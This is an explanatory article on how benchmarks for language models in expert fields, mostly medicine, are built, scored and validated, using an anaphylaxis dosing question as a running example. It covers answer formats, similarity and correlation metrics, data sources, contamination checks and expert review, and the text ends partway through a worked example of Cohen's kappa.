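# Evaluating language models in expert fields: reference answers, accuracy checks and quality metrics

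## What these benchmarks test and how to read their scores

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks for expert fields use questions that take professional training to answer, such as which drug to give first, whether a contract clause will hold up in court, how to value a bond, or why a chemical synthesis fails. Most published work is in medicine, and so are most of the examples below.

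A benchmark result is usually a single percentage. It depends on the choice of questions, the standard for a right answer, and how a person or program compared the model's answers with that standard. A reader who doesn't know these details can't say much about what the percentage means.

### Questions a lay grader cannot mark

Researchers call such questions knowledge-intensive. *KILT* (2020), a benchmark built on Wikipedia, used the term for tasks that even a human would need access to a large body of information to do. *Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Practice* (2023), a survey, also used it for tasks that rely on expertise in a particular field. For expert benchmarks, it is more useful to call a question knowledge-intensive only if a lay grader cannot tell a right answer from a fluent wrong one.

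Looking things up helps less than one might expect on GPQA, a set of 448 four-option questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to answer by searching the web. Skilled people from other fields got 34% right with more than half an hour of unrestricted web access on average, according to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Blind guessing gives 25%, and people who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65%.

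Lay readers can fail to spot an inaccurate answer, even though judging an answer should be easier than writing one. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, now a very old model, answer 150 patient questions from HealthTap, an online service where doctors reply. Four physicians rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers. Then 96 lay people read a mixture of the doctors' answers, accurate GPT-3 answers and inaccurate ones, without knowing the source. They judged the accurate GPT-3 answers valid 95% of the time, the inaccurate ones 87% of the time, and the doctors' answers 81% of the time.

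"Inaccurate" here means that most of the physicians' ratings were "maybe" or worse, which is milder than it sounds. The participants also only imagined being patients. But GPT-3's age matters less than usual, because the finding is about readers, and newer models write at least as fluently. Shekar and colleagues published the study in *NEJM AI* in 2025.

Expertise is also a matter of degree. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), annotators graded long research answers either in their own field or in a nearby one. On one criterion, their agreement with a model judge (a language model that grades answers) was 54.7% in their own field and 43.3% in a nearby one. When they reviewed their disagreements with the judge, those working in a nearby field deferred to it more often. Doctors who grade a medical benchmark may therefore lack the expertise its questions require.

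### Multiple choice and free text

Benchmark builders supply the expertise before any model is tested. In a multiple-choice benchmark, that expertise is in the answer key, which lists the correct option for each question. The model picks a letter, a program compares it with the key, and accuracy is the share of matches. Scoring costs almost nothing and needs no expert. If people have taken the same exam, their results can be compared with the model's.

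Models now do well in this format. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, ran fourteen models in September 2026 on four medical sets, three of which have a human-expert baseline:

| Benchmark | Source of the questions | Best of the fourteen models, 2026 | Human experts | GPT-4, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA-USMLE | US medical licensing exam | 94.7% | 87.0% | 86.1% |
| MedMCQA | Indian medical entrance exams | 83.8% | 90.0% | 73.7% |
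| PubMedQA | Abstracts of biomedical papers | 81.6% | 78.0% | 81.2% |

The lead over experts on PubMedQA is within the margin of error. The fourteen models included none from Anthropic and only medical variants of Google's models, so the current record may well be higher.

These figures don't show how the model chose its answer. It may have worked through the case, recognised the right option among the four, or recalled the question from its training data, since these exams are widely available online. To distinguish the first two possibilities, Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve of the models the same questions without the options and had another model judge whether each free-text answer matched the key. They left out PubMedQA, where the answer is always yes, no or maybe. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least 24 points.

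Missing knowledge doesn't account for all of that fall. Suppose a model can answer a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly among four options on the rest. Its expected accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which equals 82.3% when *k* is about 76%. Lucky guesses would then explain about 6 of the 31 points. Another part probably comes from questions that make no sense without the options, such as "which of the following is true?"

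In *Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering*, Arias-Duart, Martin-Torres and colleagues (2025) had a language model rephrase 5,621 Spanish multiple-choice exam questions as open ones for their CareQA benchmark. Fewer than half (2,769) remained after they dropped those that were unsuitable or had several valid answers. Diagnosis questions are easier to convert, because "what does this patient have?" needs no options. On such questions, *ROUNDS* (2026) reports a smaller gap, with average scores across seven models falling from 76.9% with options to 57.0% without. The models and data differ, so the comparison is rough, but the true effect may be nearer 20 points than 31.

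Altering the options also lowers scores. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), accuracy dropped substantially for nearly all models when no option was correct and the right response was to abstain. A model can also choose the right answer for the wrong reasons, as the medical AI researcher Qiao Jin points out in an overview of medical evaluation. Jin seems about right that multiple choice is worth keeping as a quick screening test, since models that fail it don't need a clinical trial, but that passing it shows little about a model's use in a clinic.

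In the free-text format, the model writes its own answer, and the grader compares it with a reference answer that experts have written or approved. This is closer to professional work than choosing a lettered option, and it reveals problems that a letter can't show, such as a missing warning, a wrong dose, or a sound conclusion supported by a bad argument. The reference answer is meant to supply the expertise, but the grader still needs some to make the comparison, because a good answer may share few words with the reference and a dangerous one may share nearly all of them.

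It is unclear how closely the two formats agree. Arias-Duart and colleagues compared up to twelve open models and found very weak correlations between multiple-choice accuracy and scores on open-ended tasks. The formats may test different abilities, or the automatic scores for the open-ended tasks, mostly based on shared words and similar measures, may have been poor measures of medical quality. Nananukul and Kejriwal's results slightly favour the second explanation. They used a model judge that agreed with an independent expert on 49 of 50 verdicts. They also compared six pairs of models, each with a larger and a smaller model from the same provider, and in every pair the larger model's lead grew when the answer options were removed. With competent grading, the two formats may therefore rank models similarly while giving very different percentages.

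### One question, three answers

A single medical question will serve as the running example from here on.

| | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | An adult has anaphylaxis. What is the first drug treatment? |
| Reference answer | Give intramuscular adrenaline (epinephrine) 0.5 mg into the outer thigh; repeat after 5 minutes if there is no improvement. |
| Answer A | Inject 500 micrograms of epinephrine into the thigh muscle and give a second dose at five minutes if the patient is no better. |
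| Answer B | Give intramuscular adrenaline (epinephrine) 5 mg into the outer thigh; repeat after 5 minutes if there is no improvement. |
| Answer C | Give intramuscular adrenaline (epinephrine) 0.5 mg into the outer thigh only if antihistamines bring no improvement. |

Anaphylaxis is a severe allergic reaction that can kill within minutes. The reference answer agrees with current British guidance. Resuscitation Council UK's *Special circumstances Guidelines* (Deakin, Benson Clarke and colleagues, 2025) recommend 500 micrograms of intramuscular adrenaline at the first suspicion of anaphylaxis, and a repeat if there is no improvement within 5 minutes. The Council's fuller guideline, *Emergency treatment of anaphylaxis* (2021), specifies the injection site as the outer front of the middle of the thigh. Its review date, May 2026, has passed, but the Council's page *Emergency treatment of anaphylactic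 reactions* still lists it as the most recent version.

Answer A is correct, although it shares almost no wording with the reference answer. It uses the drug's other name and a different unit (500 micrograms is 0.5 mg). Answer B differs from the reference answer in only one number, but it prescribes ten times the correct dose, or five full ampoules at the usual strength. Excessive doses can cause dangerously high blood pressure, heart attack and stroke, particularly when injected into a vein. Answer C has the right drug, dose and site, but it delays the injection. Resuscitation Council UK states that antihistamines must not delay adrenaline and do not help the airway, breathing or circulation.

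Even this reference answer reflects only one guideline. *Retrospective comparison between 0.3 mg and 0.5 mg dosing of intramuscular epinephrine* (2025) reports that the World Allergy Organization recommends 0.01 mg per kilogram of body weight, up to 0.5 mg, and that clinicians commonly give 0.3 mg. Under the weight-based rule, a 40-kilogram adult would get 0.4 mg. The Council's *Guidance* page about anaphylaxis describes the 5-minute interval as pragmatic, with little science behind it. A grader who has only the reference answer may not know that an answer of 0.3 mg matches common practice, unlike an answer of 5 mg.

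The three answers also illustrate different qualities that a benchmark in an expert field may try to score. Factual accuracy is whether the statements in an answer are true, and Answer B fails on it. Use of terminology is whether the answer correctly uses the professional terms the subject calls for, and Answer B does this as well as the reference answer. Reasoning is whether the steps and conditions lead properly to the conclusion. Answer C's reasoning is wrong because it makes the first treatment depend on the failure of a lesser one. Multiple-choice exams may test reasoning less than their reputation suggests. In *Medical Agents Bench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2025), four medical students graded 180 questions from well-known medical sets on a five-level scale of reasoning depth. Most of the ordinary questions in the broader collections, MMLU and MMLU-Pro,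 needed only recall or a single step.

### The measures, in small numbers

Comparing a model's answer with a reference answer often starts with counting the terms they share. Suppose the reference answer contains five professional terms and the model's answer contains four, three of which are also in the reference answer. **Precision** is the share of the model's terms that are in the reference answer, here 3/4, or 0.75. **Recall** is the share of the reference answer's terms that are in the model's answer, here 3/5, or 0.60. Because a rambling answer can have high recall and a one-word answer can have perfect precision, researchers usually report **F1**, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which here is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67. When the count covers only professional terms or concepts, the method is called terminology matching.

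Counting matching words misses synonyms unless someone has listed them. An **embedding** is a list of numbers that a trained model computes from a text, and texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. **Cosine similarity** measures how closely the directions of two embeddings match. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but for two short ones, (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A value of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle. Two texts with a high cosine similarity are about similar things but may still disagree.

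One text **entails** another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. For example, "the patient has type 2 diabetes" entails "the patient has diabetes", but the reverse does not hold. An entailment model classifies pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neither, usually with probabilities. A good one might give the diabetes pair a 0.97 probability of entailment. Below, "learned similarity" means closeness scores from embeddings or from an entailment model, and a "hybrid metric" combines learned similarity with terminology matching. General metrics, such as ROUGE (shared words) and BERTScore (embeddings), are text comparisons that weren't designed for a particular field.

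Correlations, by contrast, show whether a metric's scores rise and fall with those of experts. For example, experts might give four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, while a metric scores them 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8.

- **Pearson** correlation measures how close the paired scores come to a straight line. Here it is 0.89.
- **Spearman** correlation replaces the scores with ranks and looks only at order. The metric has swapped the top two answers, and the result is 0.80.
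- **Kendall** correlation counts pairs of answers. Of the six possible pairs, five are in the experts' order and one is reversed: (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

The Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlation coefficients all run from −1 to 1, but they have given values from 0.67 to 0.89 for the same four answers. It is therefore a mistake to compare one study's Kendall value with another's Pearson value.

A high correlation also doesn't establish a cause. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the hidden question, as a rough test of whether the question had appeared in their training data. Models that reconstructed more questions also tended to have higher multiple-choice accuracy (Pearson correlation 0.87). Memorised exams could produce this pattern, but so could general ability, since a stronger model would be better at both tasks. The breakdown by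 question favours general ability, because every model answered most questions correctly without being able to reconstruct them (56% to 71% of the total, depending on the model).

### The order of the work

Developers of a benchmark like this first collect questions and reference answers from professional sources, then check that the reference answers are right. Next, they decide what to score (accuracy, terminology, reasoning or some mixture) before choosing a metric. The last step is metric validation, which tests whether the metric's scores agree with expert judgement and respond to real errors. Readers can check a finished benchmark in the same order. Later steps seldom correct earlier mistakes. If the reference answer had contained 5 mg by mistake, Answer B would match it word for word, and even a very good metric would give the overdose full marks.

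## Building questions and reference answers from professional sources

Benchmark builders usually start with a source that the profession already trusts. They extract questions or facts from it, take a sample, write or adapt the reference answers, and record where each answer came from. The source affects every later step because it determines who vouches for the answers and how likely they are to appear in a model's training data.

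### Choosing the source

Builders mostly draw on five kinds of source. The ratings here are rough, and a particular exam or guideline can differ a good deal from them.

| Source | Authority | Coverage | Licence and access | Age | Chance of being in training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing exams | High for official papers, lower for practice questions | The whole syllabus, with much recall | Often unclear, though papers circulate widely | Keys date from the exam year | High |
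| Textbooks | High for settled knowledge | Broad, with few decisions about individual patients | Publishers usually hold copyright | Often years behind practice | High for the text, lower for newly written questions |
| Clinical guidelines | High | One condition at a time, with gaps where evidence is thin | Usually free to read, with varying terms for reuse | Dated editions that can change yearly | High for older editions, low for recent changes |
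| Case records | Shows what clinicians did, which may not have been best | Realistic, but limited to one hospital's patients | Requires ethics approval and removal of identities | Exact dates | Low while the records stay private |
| Questions from practice | Depends on the expert who answers | What people really ask, unevenly spread | Simple if experts write them, harder for online posts | Usually recent | Low for new questions, higher for public forums |

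In medicine, guidelines are probably the most authoritative source. According to *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), expert panels develop them by combining the evidence and weighing the benefits and harms of each action. Consensus statements and position papers are also loosely called guidelines, but they are often based on weaker evidence.

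The source of the questions also limits what a score can show. Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* that exam questions often leave out context a clinician would need. The models they tested did much worse on decisions taken from hospital data than on exams. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes a similar comparison within one benchmark, using 1,536 items that physicians wrote at three levels. Ten models scored between 0.975 and 0.997 on guideline knowledge, but only 0.292 to 0.658 on standardised clinical scenarios and 0.182 to 0.447 on real-world laboratory scenarios. The levels differ in difficulty as well as source, but a test of guideline knowledge alone would have left almost no room to distinguish the models.

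### TCM-ED: turning an exam into a dataset

*TCMBench* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests models on traditional Chinese medicine, which has its own theory, diagnoses and remedies and which earlier medical benchmarks had largely left out. Its dataset, TCM-ED, uses China's licensing exam for practitioners of this medicine, so an answer counts as correct if it would be marked correct on the exam, whether or not the treatment works.

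With advice from experts, the team screened a bank of practice questions so that the dataset would cover every question type and branch of the exam. They cleaned the PDF files, then used a program to extract each question, its options, the correct answer and the official explanation. The program used rule templates, which are fixed patterns (for instance, the letter after the word "Answer" is the correct option), and saved the results in JSON, a structured text format. The team then drew 100 questions at random for each combination of branch and question type, or took all of them if there were fewer than 100.

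| Question type | Format | Groups | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1/A2 | A single question or short case with five options | – | 1,600 |
| A3 | One patient's case followed by several questions | 198 | 642 |
| B1 | Several questions that share the same five options | 1,481 | 3,231 |
| Total | | | 5,473 |

Extraction can introduce new errors. Rule templates fail when a page departs from the expected layout, and Yue and colleagues do not report how often that happened. In *TCMQA*, Huang, Lin and Lin (2026) instead used a language model to convert PDFs of similar exam material. They kept the 38,279 items that had exactly five options and an answer. This filter catches missing options but not misread answer letters. Licensed practitioners could flag faulty items during the study, but they saw only 5,250 of the questions, or about 14%.

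Exam banks also contain repeats and badly worded items. *LingLanMedBench* (2026), another benchmark in traditional Chinese medicine, removed duplicates by computing a short code, or fingerprint, from each text and comparing the codes. It also rewrote unclear questions and discarded those that couldn't be repaired, which left 1,832 licensing questions. Yue and colleagues describe no comparable step.

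The cap of 100 stops large branches from outweighing small ones, but it doesn't balance the question types. It seems to have applied to groups, and each B1 group contains several questions, so B1 questions make up 59% of the dataset and weigh most heavily in the total scores. ZhongJing-TCM, a small model specialised in this medicine, got 35.4% right on A1/A2 questions and 21.8% on B1, for a total of 27.0%. The total printed for ChatGPT, 43.98%, cannot be right because it is lower than its score on any of the three types. Recomputing it from those scores gives about 45%, which puts ChatGPT slightly ahead of the Chinese model ChatGLM, although the paper concludes that it is slightly behind.

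These scores are out of date. GPT-4 had the highest score in 2024, 59.9%, just below the exam's 60% pass mark. Huang, Lin and Lin tested only small open models on their questions, and the best scored 78.0%.

Sample size matters most when a builder wants scores by subject. For a model that gets about half the answers right, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), where *n* is the number of questions. With 100 questions, that is about 10 points either way. *TCM-3CEval* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) draws 450 questions from textbooks, classical texts and clinical cases, with 30 to 40 for each subject. Experts reviewed and revised the questions, but a subject with 30 questions still has a margin of about 18 points, which is too wide to rank most models on that subject. The true margin is even wider when questions share a case or a set of options, because a model that misreads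 the case may miss all of them.

Only 1,300 of the 5,473 questions, or 24%, come with an official explanation. Every comparison of free-text answers in TCMBench depends on those 1,300.

### Could the models have seen the questions?

Contamination means that the test questions, or close copies, were in a model's training data, so a right answer may come from memory. Yue and colleagues write that they used actual practice questions from the exam to prevent this. It is hard to see how that would work, since candidates buy, share and discuss practice questions. Huang, Lin and Lin collected part of their dataset from a web-crawled archive of past licensing papers, so anyone gathering training data could have found similar material. The PDF format may have given some protection, since text is harder to extract from PDFs.

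The claim needed a test, and other builders have used several:

- **Searching the web.** For *PersianMedQA* (2025), a benchmark from Iranian residency exams, the builders searched for the exact wording of a random sample of fewer than 50 questions, and most searches found no match. This is cheap, but it misses books, private collections and paraphrases.
- **Comparing years.** The same builders compared accuracy across exams from 2011 to 2024. Memorised questions should give higher scores for the older papers, but accuracy held up on the 2023 and 2024 questions, which most of the models were too old to have seen. *LiveMedBench* (2026), which draws its cases from online medical discussions, had a different result. Its 38 models did consistently worse on cases dated after their training data ended. Memory could explain the drop, and so could new medical knowledge in the later cases.
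- **Asking for the rest of the text.** For *MedFact* (2025), the builders gave each model the first half of an item and compared its continuation with the real second half. The overlap was negligible. The hidden-question test by Nananukul and Kejriwal is similar, but a model can sometimes infer the question from the options. A model may also remember which option was right without being able to recite the question.

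Yue and colleagues report none of these tests. One TCMQA result might point to memorised answer keys. On 616 questions that all three practitioners got wrong, the best model on the shared questions was right 87.3% of the time, about the same as its 86.7% average. Some of those keys are probably wrong, and a model working from knowledge alone should disagree with a wrong key. But much weaker models also scored about the same on these questions as they did on average, and the practitioners spent a median of only 23.5 seconds on a question, so their mistakes may be a poor measure of difficulty. Huang, Lin and Lin did not test for contamination.

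Other medical benchmarks share this problem with TCM-ED. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) audited 56 of them and found widespread contamination risks that the builders had done nothing to reduce. Using textbooks instead of exams wouldn't remove the problem. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that models given extra training on medical texts had memorised 10% to 20% of the 30-token passages tested (a token is a word or part of one). A builder who uses a textbook should therefore write new questions about its content instead of copying its exercises.

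The stronger remedies are to keep replacing the questions or to keep them private, though outsiders can't check the answers to private questions. *TCM-Eval* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also started from national licensing exams, but it was designed to be extended. For TCM-ED, nobody has shown that the questions were new to the models of 2024. Scores from later models are more suspect, because the same material had more time to enter their training data.

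### Patient records and guidelines

Case records avoid most of this problem, but they require permissions, and their answers are less certain. For *PsychBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 300 real inpatient cases, 100 from each of three psychiatric hospitals in Beijing, Wuhu and Dali. They included only patients admitted after 2022, to avoid distortions from the COVID-19 pandemic. The mix of cases followed each hospital's pattern of diagnoses, mainly schizophrenia and mood disorders. The team removed identifying details, and the ethics committees of all participating institutions approved the study.

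An independent committee of psychiatrists checked the data and supplied reference answers for five tasks, including diagnosis, choice of medication and questions about the patient's course in hospital. The medication answers, unlike the others, are based on what the patient's doctors prescribed at discharge.

The number of cases came from a power analysis, a calculation of how large a sample must be to detect a difference of a given size. The analysis assumed a difference of half a standard deviation and gave a minimum of 86 patients, well below the 300 in the dataset. In the diagnosis task, however, GPT-4's scores had a standard deviation of about 40 points from case to case, so half a standard deviation is about 20 points, and GPT-4 led the next model by only 3. The dataset can therefore separate good models from bad ones, but it is too small to rank the leaders.

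Guidelines give clearer answers and involve no patients. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) reports on 142 questions that one general practitioner wrote from Australian guidelines and official schedules. They cover, for example, which medicines the state subsidises, what a doctor may bill, and when a child needs a vaccine. Each question describes an invented case and has one checkable answer. Thirty questions are public, and Epstein keeps the other 112 private.

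Because each reference answer comes from a specific clause, Epstein could ask every question twice, once alone and once with the clause supplied. Of 791 failures across 28 models, 684 (86%) disappeared when the model had the clause. Most of the errors were therefore failures to recall the current rule rather than to apply it. This test can't be run on exam questions whose answer key gives only a letter.

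Training on the source guideline doesn't invalidate a model's results, because the benchmark tests knowledge of the rules. But models may give rules from outdated editions. On one private question about a recently changed vaccine recommendation, all 28 models were wrong, and 25 of them gave the earlier Australian rule. All 28 answered correctly when given the new clause.

In these runs, from July to October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro scored highest, at 92.7%, and the weakest model scored 51.5%. The small sample is a limitation here too, since Epstein calculates that it would take about 350 questions to establish that a model scoring 92.7% falls short of a 95% standard. The answer keys are also less well supported than PsychBench's, because one doctor wrote them and nobody has reviewed them independently.

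### Law, finance and science

Law exams often ask for essays. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) used 340 exams from 116 courses at the University of Zurich, dating from 2016 to 2023. Law professors wrote the questions and the model answers. The team downloaded the exams from a public website, obtained the dean's approval to publish them, and released them under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit. The licence is unusually clear for exam material, but contamination is more likely because the exams were already public.

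LEXam contains 2,841 open questions and 4,696 multiple-choice questions. Fan and colleagues made the multiple-choice questions from 398 multiple-choice and 363 true-or-false exam questions, which they split into single statements and recombined in groups of two to five. The model picks the option that correctly labels each statement true or false. Two statements can be true or false in 2² = 4 ways and five statements in 2⁵ = 32 ways, so a question can have up to 32 options, which makes guessing much less effective than with four. In results that include models from early 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2, got 52.5% of the 16-option questions right. Because the 4,696 questions come from only 761 originals, they provide less independent evidence than the same number of separately written questions would.

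For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals to write 500 legal and 600 finance tasks. Those writing legal tasks had a law degree, and those writing finance tasks had a master's degree, a financial analyst's charter or at least six years' experience. The professionals based the tasks on questions that clients had asked them or that they or their colleagues would care about. The team took no questions from exams and discouraged exam-like ones. For each task, the professionals also wrote a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria, 19,356 in all, and a second expert reviewed and edited the work. The team published all 1,100 tasks and kept a further set private to monitor contamination.

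For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) had 38 specialists write 80 tasks, 20 each in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Each task is one that a professional might give to a junior colleague, and calls for a report of several pages. Writers could use only documents publicly available online, and could contribute at most five tasks each. Each task took 10 to 20 hours, including writing 15 to 60 criteria and grading three sample answers. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage, so even well-paid specialists' first drafts often need revision. The team planned to keep half of the dataset private.

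Newly written tasks are the most realistic and the least exposed to contamination, but each takes 10 to 20 hours, so few builders can produce thousands of them.

### What form the reference takes

A builder can store the expected answer in several forms, and each allows different kinds of scoring later. For the anaphylaxis question, they might look like this:

| Form | Example | What it permits | What it can miss |
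|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | "Adrenaline", from a list of five drugs | Automatic accuracy scores | Dose, route and timing |
| Explanation | Why adrenaline comes first and antihistamines can't replace it | Comparison with the model's reasoning | Details that the exam question didn't need |
| Full answer | "Give intramuscular adrenaline (epinephrine) 0.5 mg into the outer thigh…" | Text comparison, terminology matching, checks of single claims | Other correct answers |
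| List of required facts | Adrenaline; into a muscle; 0.5 mg; outer thigh; repeat after 5 minutes if no better; no waiting for antihistamines | Separate credit for each fact and penalties for dangerous statements | Anything the experts left off the list |

If the reference answer were only "adrenaline", Answers A, B and C would all pass, including the one with the tenfold overdose and the one with the delayed injection. Grading against the list of facts would distinguish them.

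A key also needs a controlled answer format. In an early version of AusClinBench, exact matching marked "the entire limb" wrong because the stored key read "entire_limb". After Epstein replaced nine free-text keys of this kind with fixed options, the number of cases in which a model was wrong even with the rule supplied fell from 168 to 77. Some of that fall may be because choosing from a list is easier.

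Explanations such as the 1,300 in TCM-ED are convenient because they already exist and carry the exam's authority. But they are meant to help candidates understand one answer, and a model can give a sound explanation that emphasises different points.

*SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026), a study of answering questions from British clinical guidelines, uses full reference answers produced in three ways. For 96 questions on acute care, the answers are lines selected from the guideline. For 50 questions, mostly on cancer care, clinicians wrote the answers in their own words. For 500 questions on national guidelines, GPT-4o mini generated cases, questions and matching passages, which experts then reviewed. The last method comes from *Building a Silver-Standard Dataset from NICE Guidelines for Clinical LLMs* (2025), where "silver standard" means material that a model drafts and people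 check.

Each method can favour certain systems. References made of lines selected from a guideline keep its exact wording, which helps systems that also answer by selecting lines. That approach did best overall in the study by Ive and colleagues, and the form of the references may have helped it. References written by a model can favour that model. Wang, Jung and colleagues point to an earlier benchmark in which Gemini 2.5 Pro generated both the criteria and the reference answers, then scored above 97%. They therefore banned language models from every stage of writing ProfBench.

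PRBench, ProfBench and HealthBench (a benchmark of health conversations) use lists of required facts. These lists take the most expert time, but they are the most flexible form of reference answer. An editor can turn a list into a full answer, and a full answer into a key, but can't recover the dose from a key that contains only "adrenaline". It makes sense to collect the most detailed form that the budget allows, even if the first version of the benchmark scores answers only against a key.

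### When several answers are right

Professionals often have more than one acceptable option, so grading against a single reference marks some good answers wrong. Suppose three drugs would suit a patient equally well and the doctor prescribed one of them. A model that picks among the three at random will match the record only a third of the time, even though every answer it gives is suitable.

PsychBench uses the discharge prescription as its reference answer for medication, though Wang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it is not the only valid answer. On average, the first choice of their 16 models matched the reference in 10.6% of cases. Some mismatches were mistakes, such as antidepressants for patients with pronounced manic symptoms, but others may have been reasonable alternatives, so the 10.6% doesn't measure how often the models prescribe well. To help with this, the team also had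 specialist psychiatrists review medication recommendations in a separate study with doctors.

The usual remedy is to store several references, compare the model's answer with each, and keep the best score. Averaging the scores would penalize a correct answer, since one that scores 1.0 against one valid reference and 0.4 against another would get 0.7. For the anaphylaxis question, one reference could give the British dose of 0.5 mg and another the common dose of 0.3 mg. Each reference must be complete, so that a model can't earn full marks by mixing parts of two incompatible treatments. If the reference is a list of facts, the builder can write the alternatives into a single criterion, such as "0.3 to 0.5 mg".

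Sometimes it is better to narrow the question. A question that asks for the dose under current British guidance needs only one reference answer. PRBench similarly encouraged its writers to hint at the relevant country or state, because a legal answer may be right in one place and wrong in another.

For some questions, the source makes no recommendation. AusClinBench has five questions about immunisation where the guideline gives no directive, and the correct answer is to say that the evidence is insufficient. The models gave a directive anyway in 115 of 140 answers (82%). A benchmark needs "no recommendation" reference answers to detect this kind of overconfidence.

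### Recording where each answer came from

The last step is to record the source of each answer. This takes little time while writing the question, but the details are very hard to reconstruct afterwards. Each AusClinBench question has a record of the source's web address, the date of access, the exact sentence that supports the reference answer, and the date the rule took effect. A program regularly fetches each source again and checks that the sentence is still there.

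One record per question is too coarse for longer answers. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* separately links each criterion that makes a medical claim to a passage in a specific version of the source. The anaphylaxis reference answer would need at least two links because it draws on two Resuscitation Council UK documents. If the Council changes one document, the builder can see which part of the answer to revise.

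An answer can be outdated even when its source is carefully recorded. One AusClinBench key, taken from a 2017 review, gave ten years, or until age 21, as the minimum length of preventive treatment for a teenager after acute rheumatic fever. The Australian guideline had changed the minimum in 2020 to five years or until age 21, whichever is longer. Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current answer and were marked wrong until Epstein corrected the key in October 2026. The automatic check probably did not help, because the sentence in the old review had not changed. A record should therefore also name the body that issues the current rule, so that someone can look for a newer edition as well as confirm the old quotation.

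## Checking that the reference answers are right

A reference answer can have a well-documented source and still be wrong. The program may have copied the source incorrectly, the source may contain a mistake, or the question may have a second good answer that nobody considered. Experts need time to find these faults, and many benchmark builders report little expert checking. Chen and colleagues found no clear data audit or expert review in 31 of the 56 medical benchmarks they examined (55%).

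The MedCheck audit scores each benchmark against 46 criteria. A language model proposed the scores, then three language-processing researchers with experience in clinical informatics corrected them. The audit used only public papers, code and websites, so some benchmark builders may have checked their answers without writing about it.

### How reference answers go wrong

The anaphylaxis question could acquire a bad reference answer in at least five ways:

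| Fault | Example | Check most likely to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty source | A revision website prints the wrong dose | Compare with a second, independent source |
| Extraction error | "0.5 mg" becomes "5 mg" | Compare with the original page |
| Ambiguous question | The question leaves out the patient's age, and small children need less | Have experts answer without seeing the reference answer |
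| Two defensible answers | The reference accepts 0.5 mg but not 0.3 mg | Ask experts for every answer they would accept |
| Changed guidance | A new edition changes the dose | Set a date for looking again |

Extraction errors are the easiest to settle, because the original page shows what the text should be. For *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark made from Japanese financial certification exams, people reviewed the text that a program had extracted. In early runs, the program had extracted a list of conditions inside a question as the answer options, and had copied "continued on the next page" into the text of some questions.

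Other keys are wrong in the source dataset. For *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning*, Shao and colleagues had medical students remove faulty questions from existing medical datasets before reusing the rest. One key listed the glossopharyngeal nerve, instead of the trigeminal, as the cranial nerve associated with chewing. A MedQA question about a patient with dermatitis was missing its figure, and the remaining text was not enough for a diagnosis.

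Many faults are milder than a wrong answer. Reviewers for *VietMed-MCQ* (2026), a multiple-choice set on Vietnamese traditional medicine, checked a sample of 500 questions and flagged 29 (5.8%). Eleven had ambiguous options, such as two synonyms for hypertension listed as separate choices. Eight used outdated or inconsistent terms, some of them from old textbooks, and six required more specialised knowledge than practitioners normally have. The remaining four had factual errors, several defensible answers or bad grammar. Twenty-one of the 29 needed only a small change in terminology, which leaves eight (1.6%) with a potentially serious problem. Published error rates can differ several-fold just because one team counts awkward wording and another counts only wrong reference answers.

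### Two independent reviews

The usual safeguard is to have two experts review every item without consulting each other. Ideally, each expert first answers the question without seeing the reference answer, lists every answer they would accept, and notes any missing information. They then see the reference answer and its source, and decide whether the answer is right.

Whether reviewers answer a question before or after seeing the answer key affects the check. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), Google researchers recruited 18 US primary care physicians to recheck the MedQA test set, with at least three physicians for each question. The options chosen by any two physicians overlapped by about 50% on average before they saw the key and about 75% afterwards. Some of that rise is legitimate, since a doctor may recognise a better answer on seeing it, but some is probably deference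 to the key. That deference would go unnoticed if reviewers saw the key from the start.

Builders should also report how often the reviewers agreed, but the plain percentage can mislead. If nearly all the answers are right, two reviewers who approve everything without reading it will agree all the time. **Cohen's kappa** corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the reviewers agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them says "right" and "wrong". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two reviewers check 100 reference answers:

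| | Second reviewer: right | Second reviewer: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: right | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| First reviewer: wrong | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

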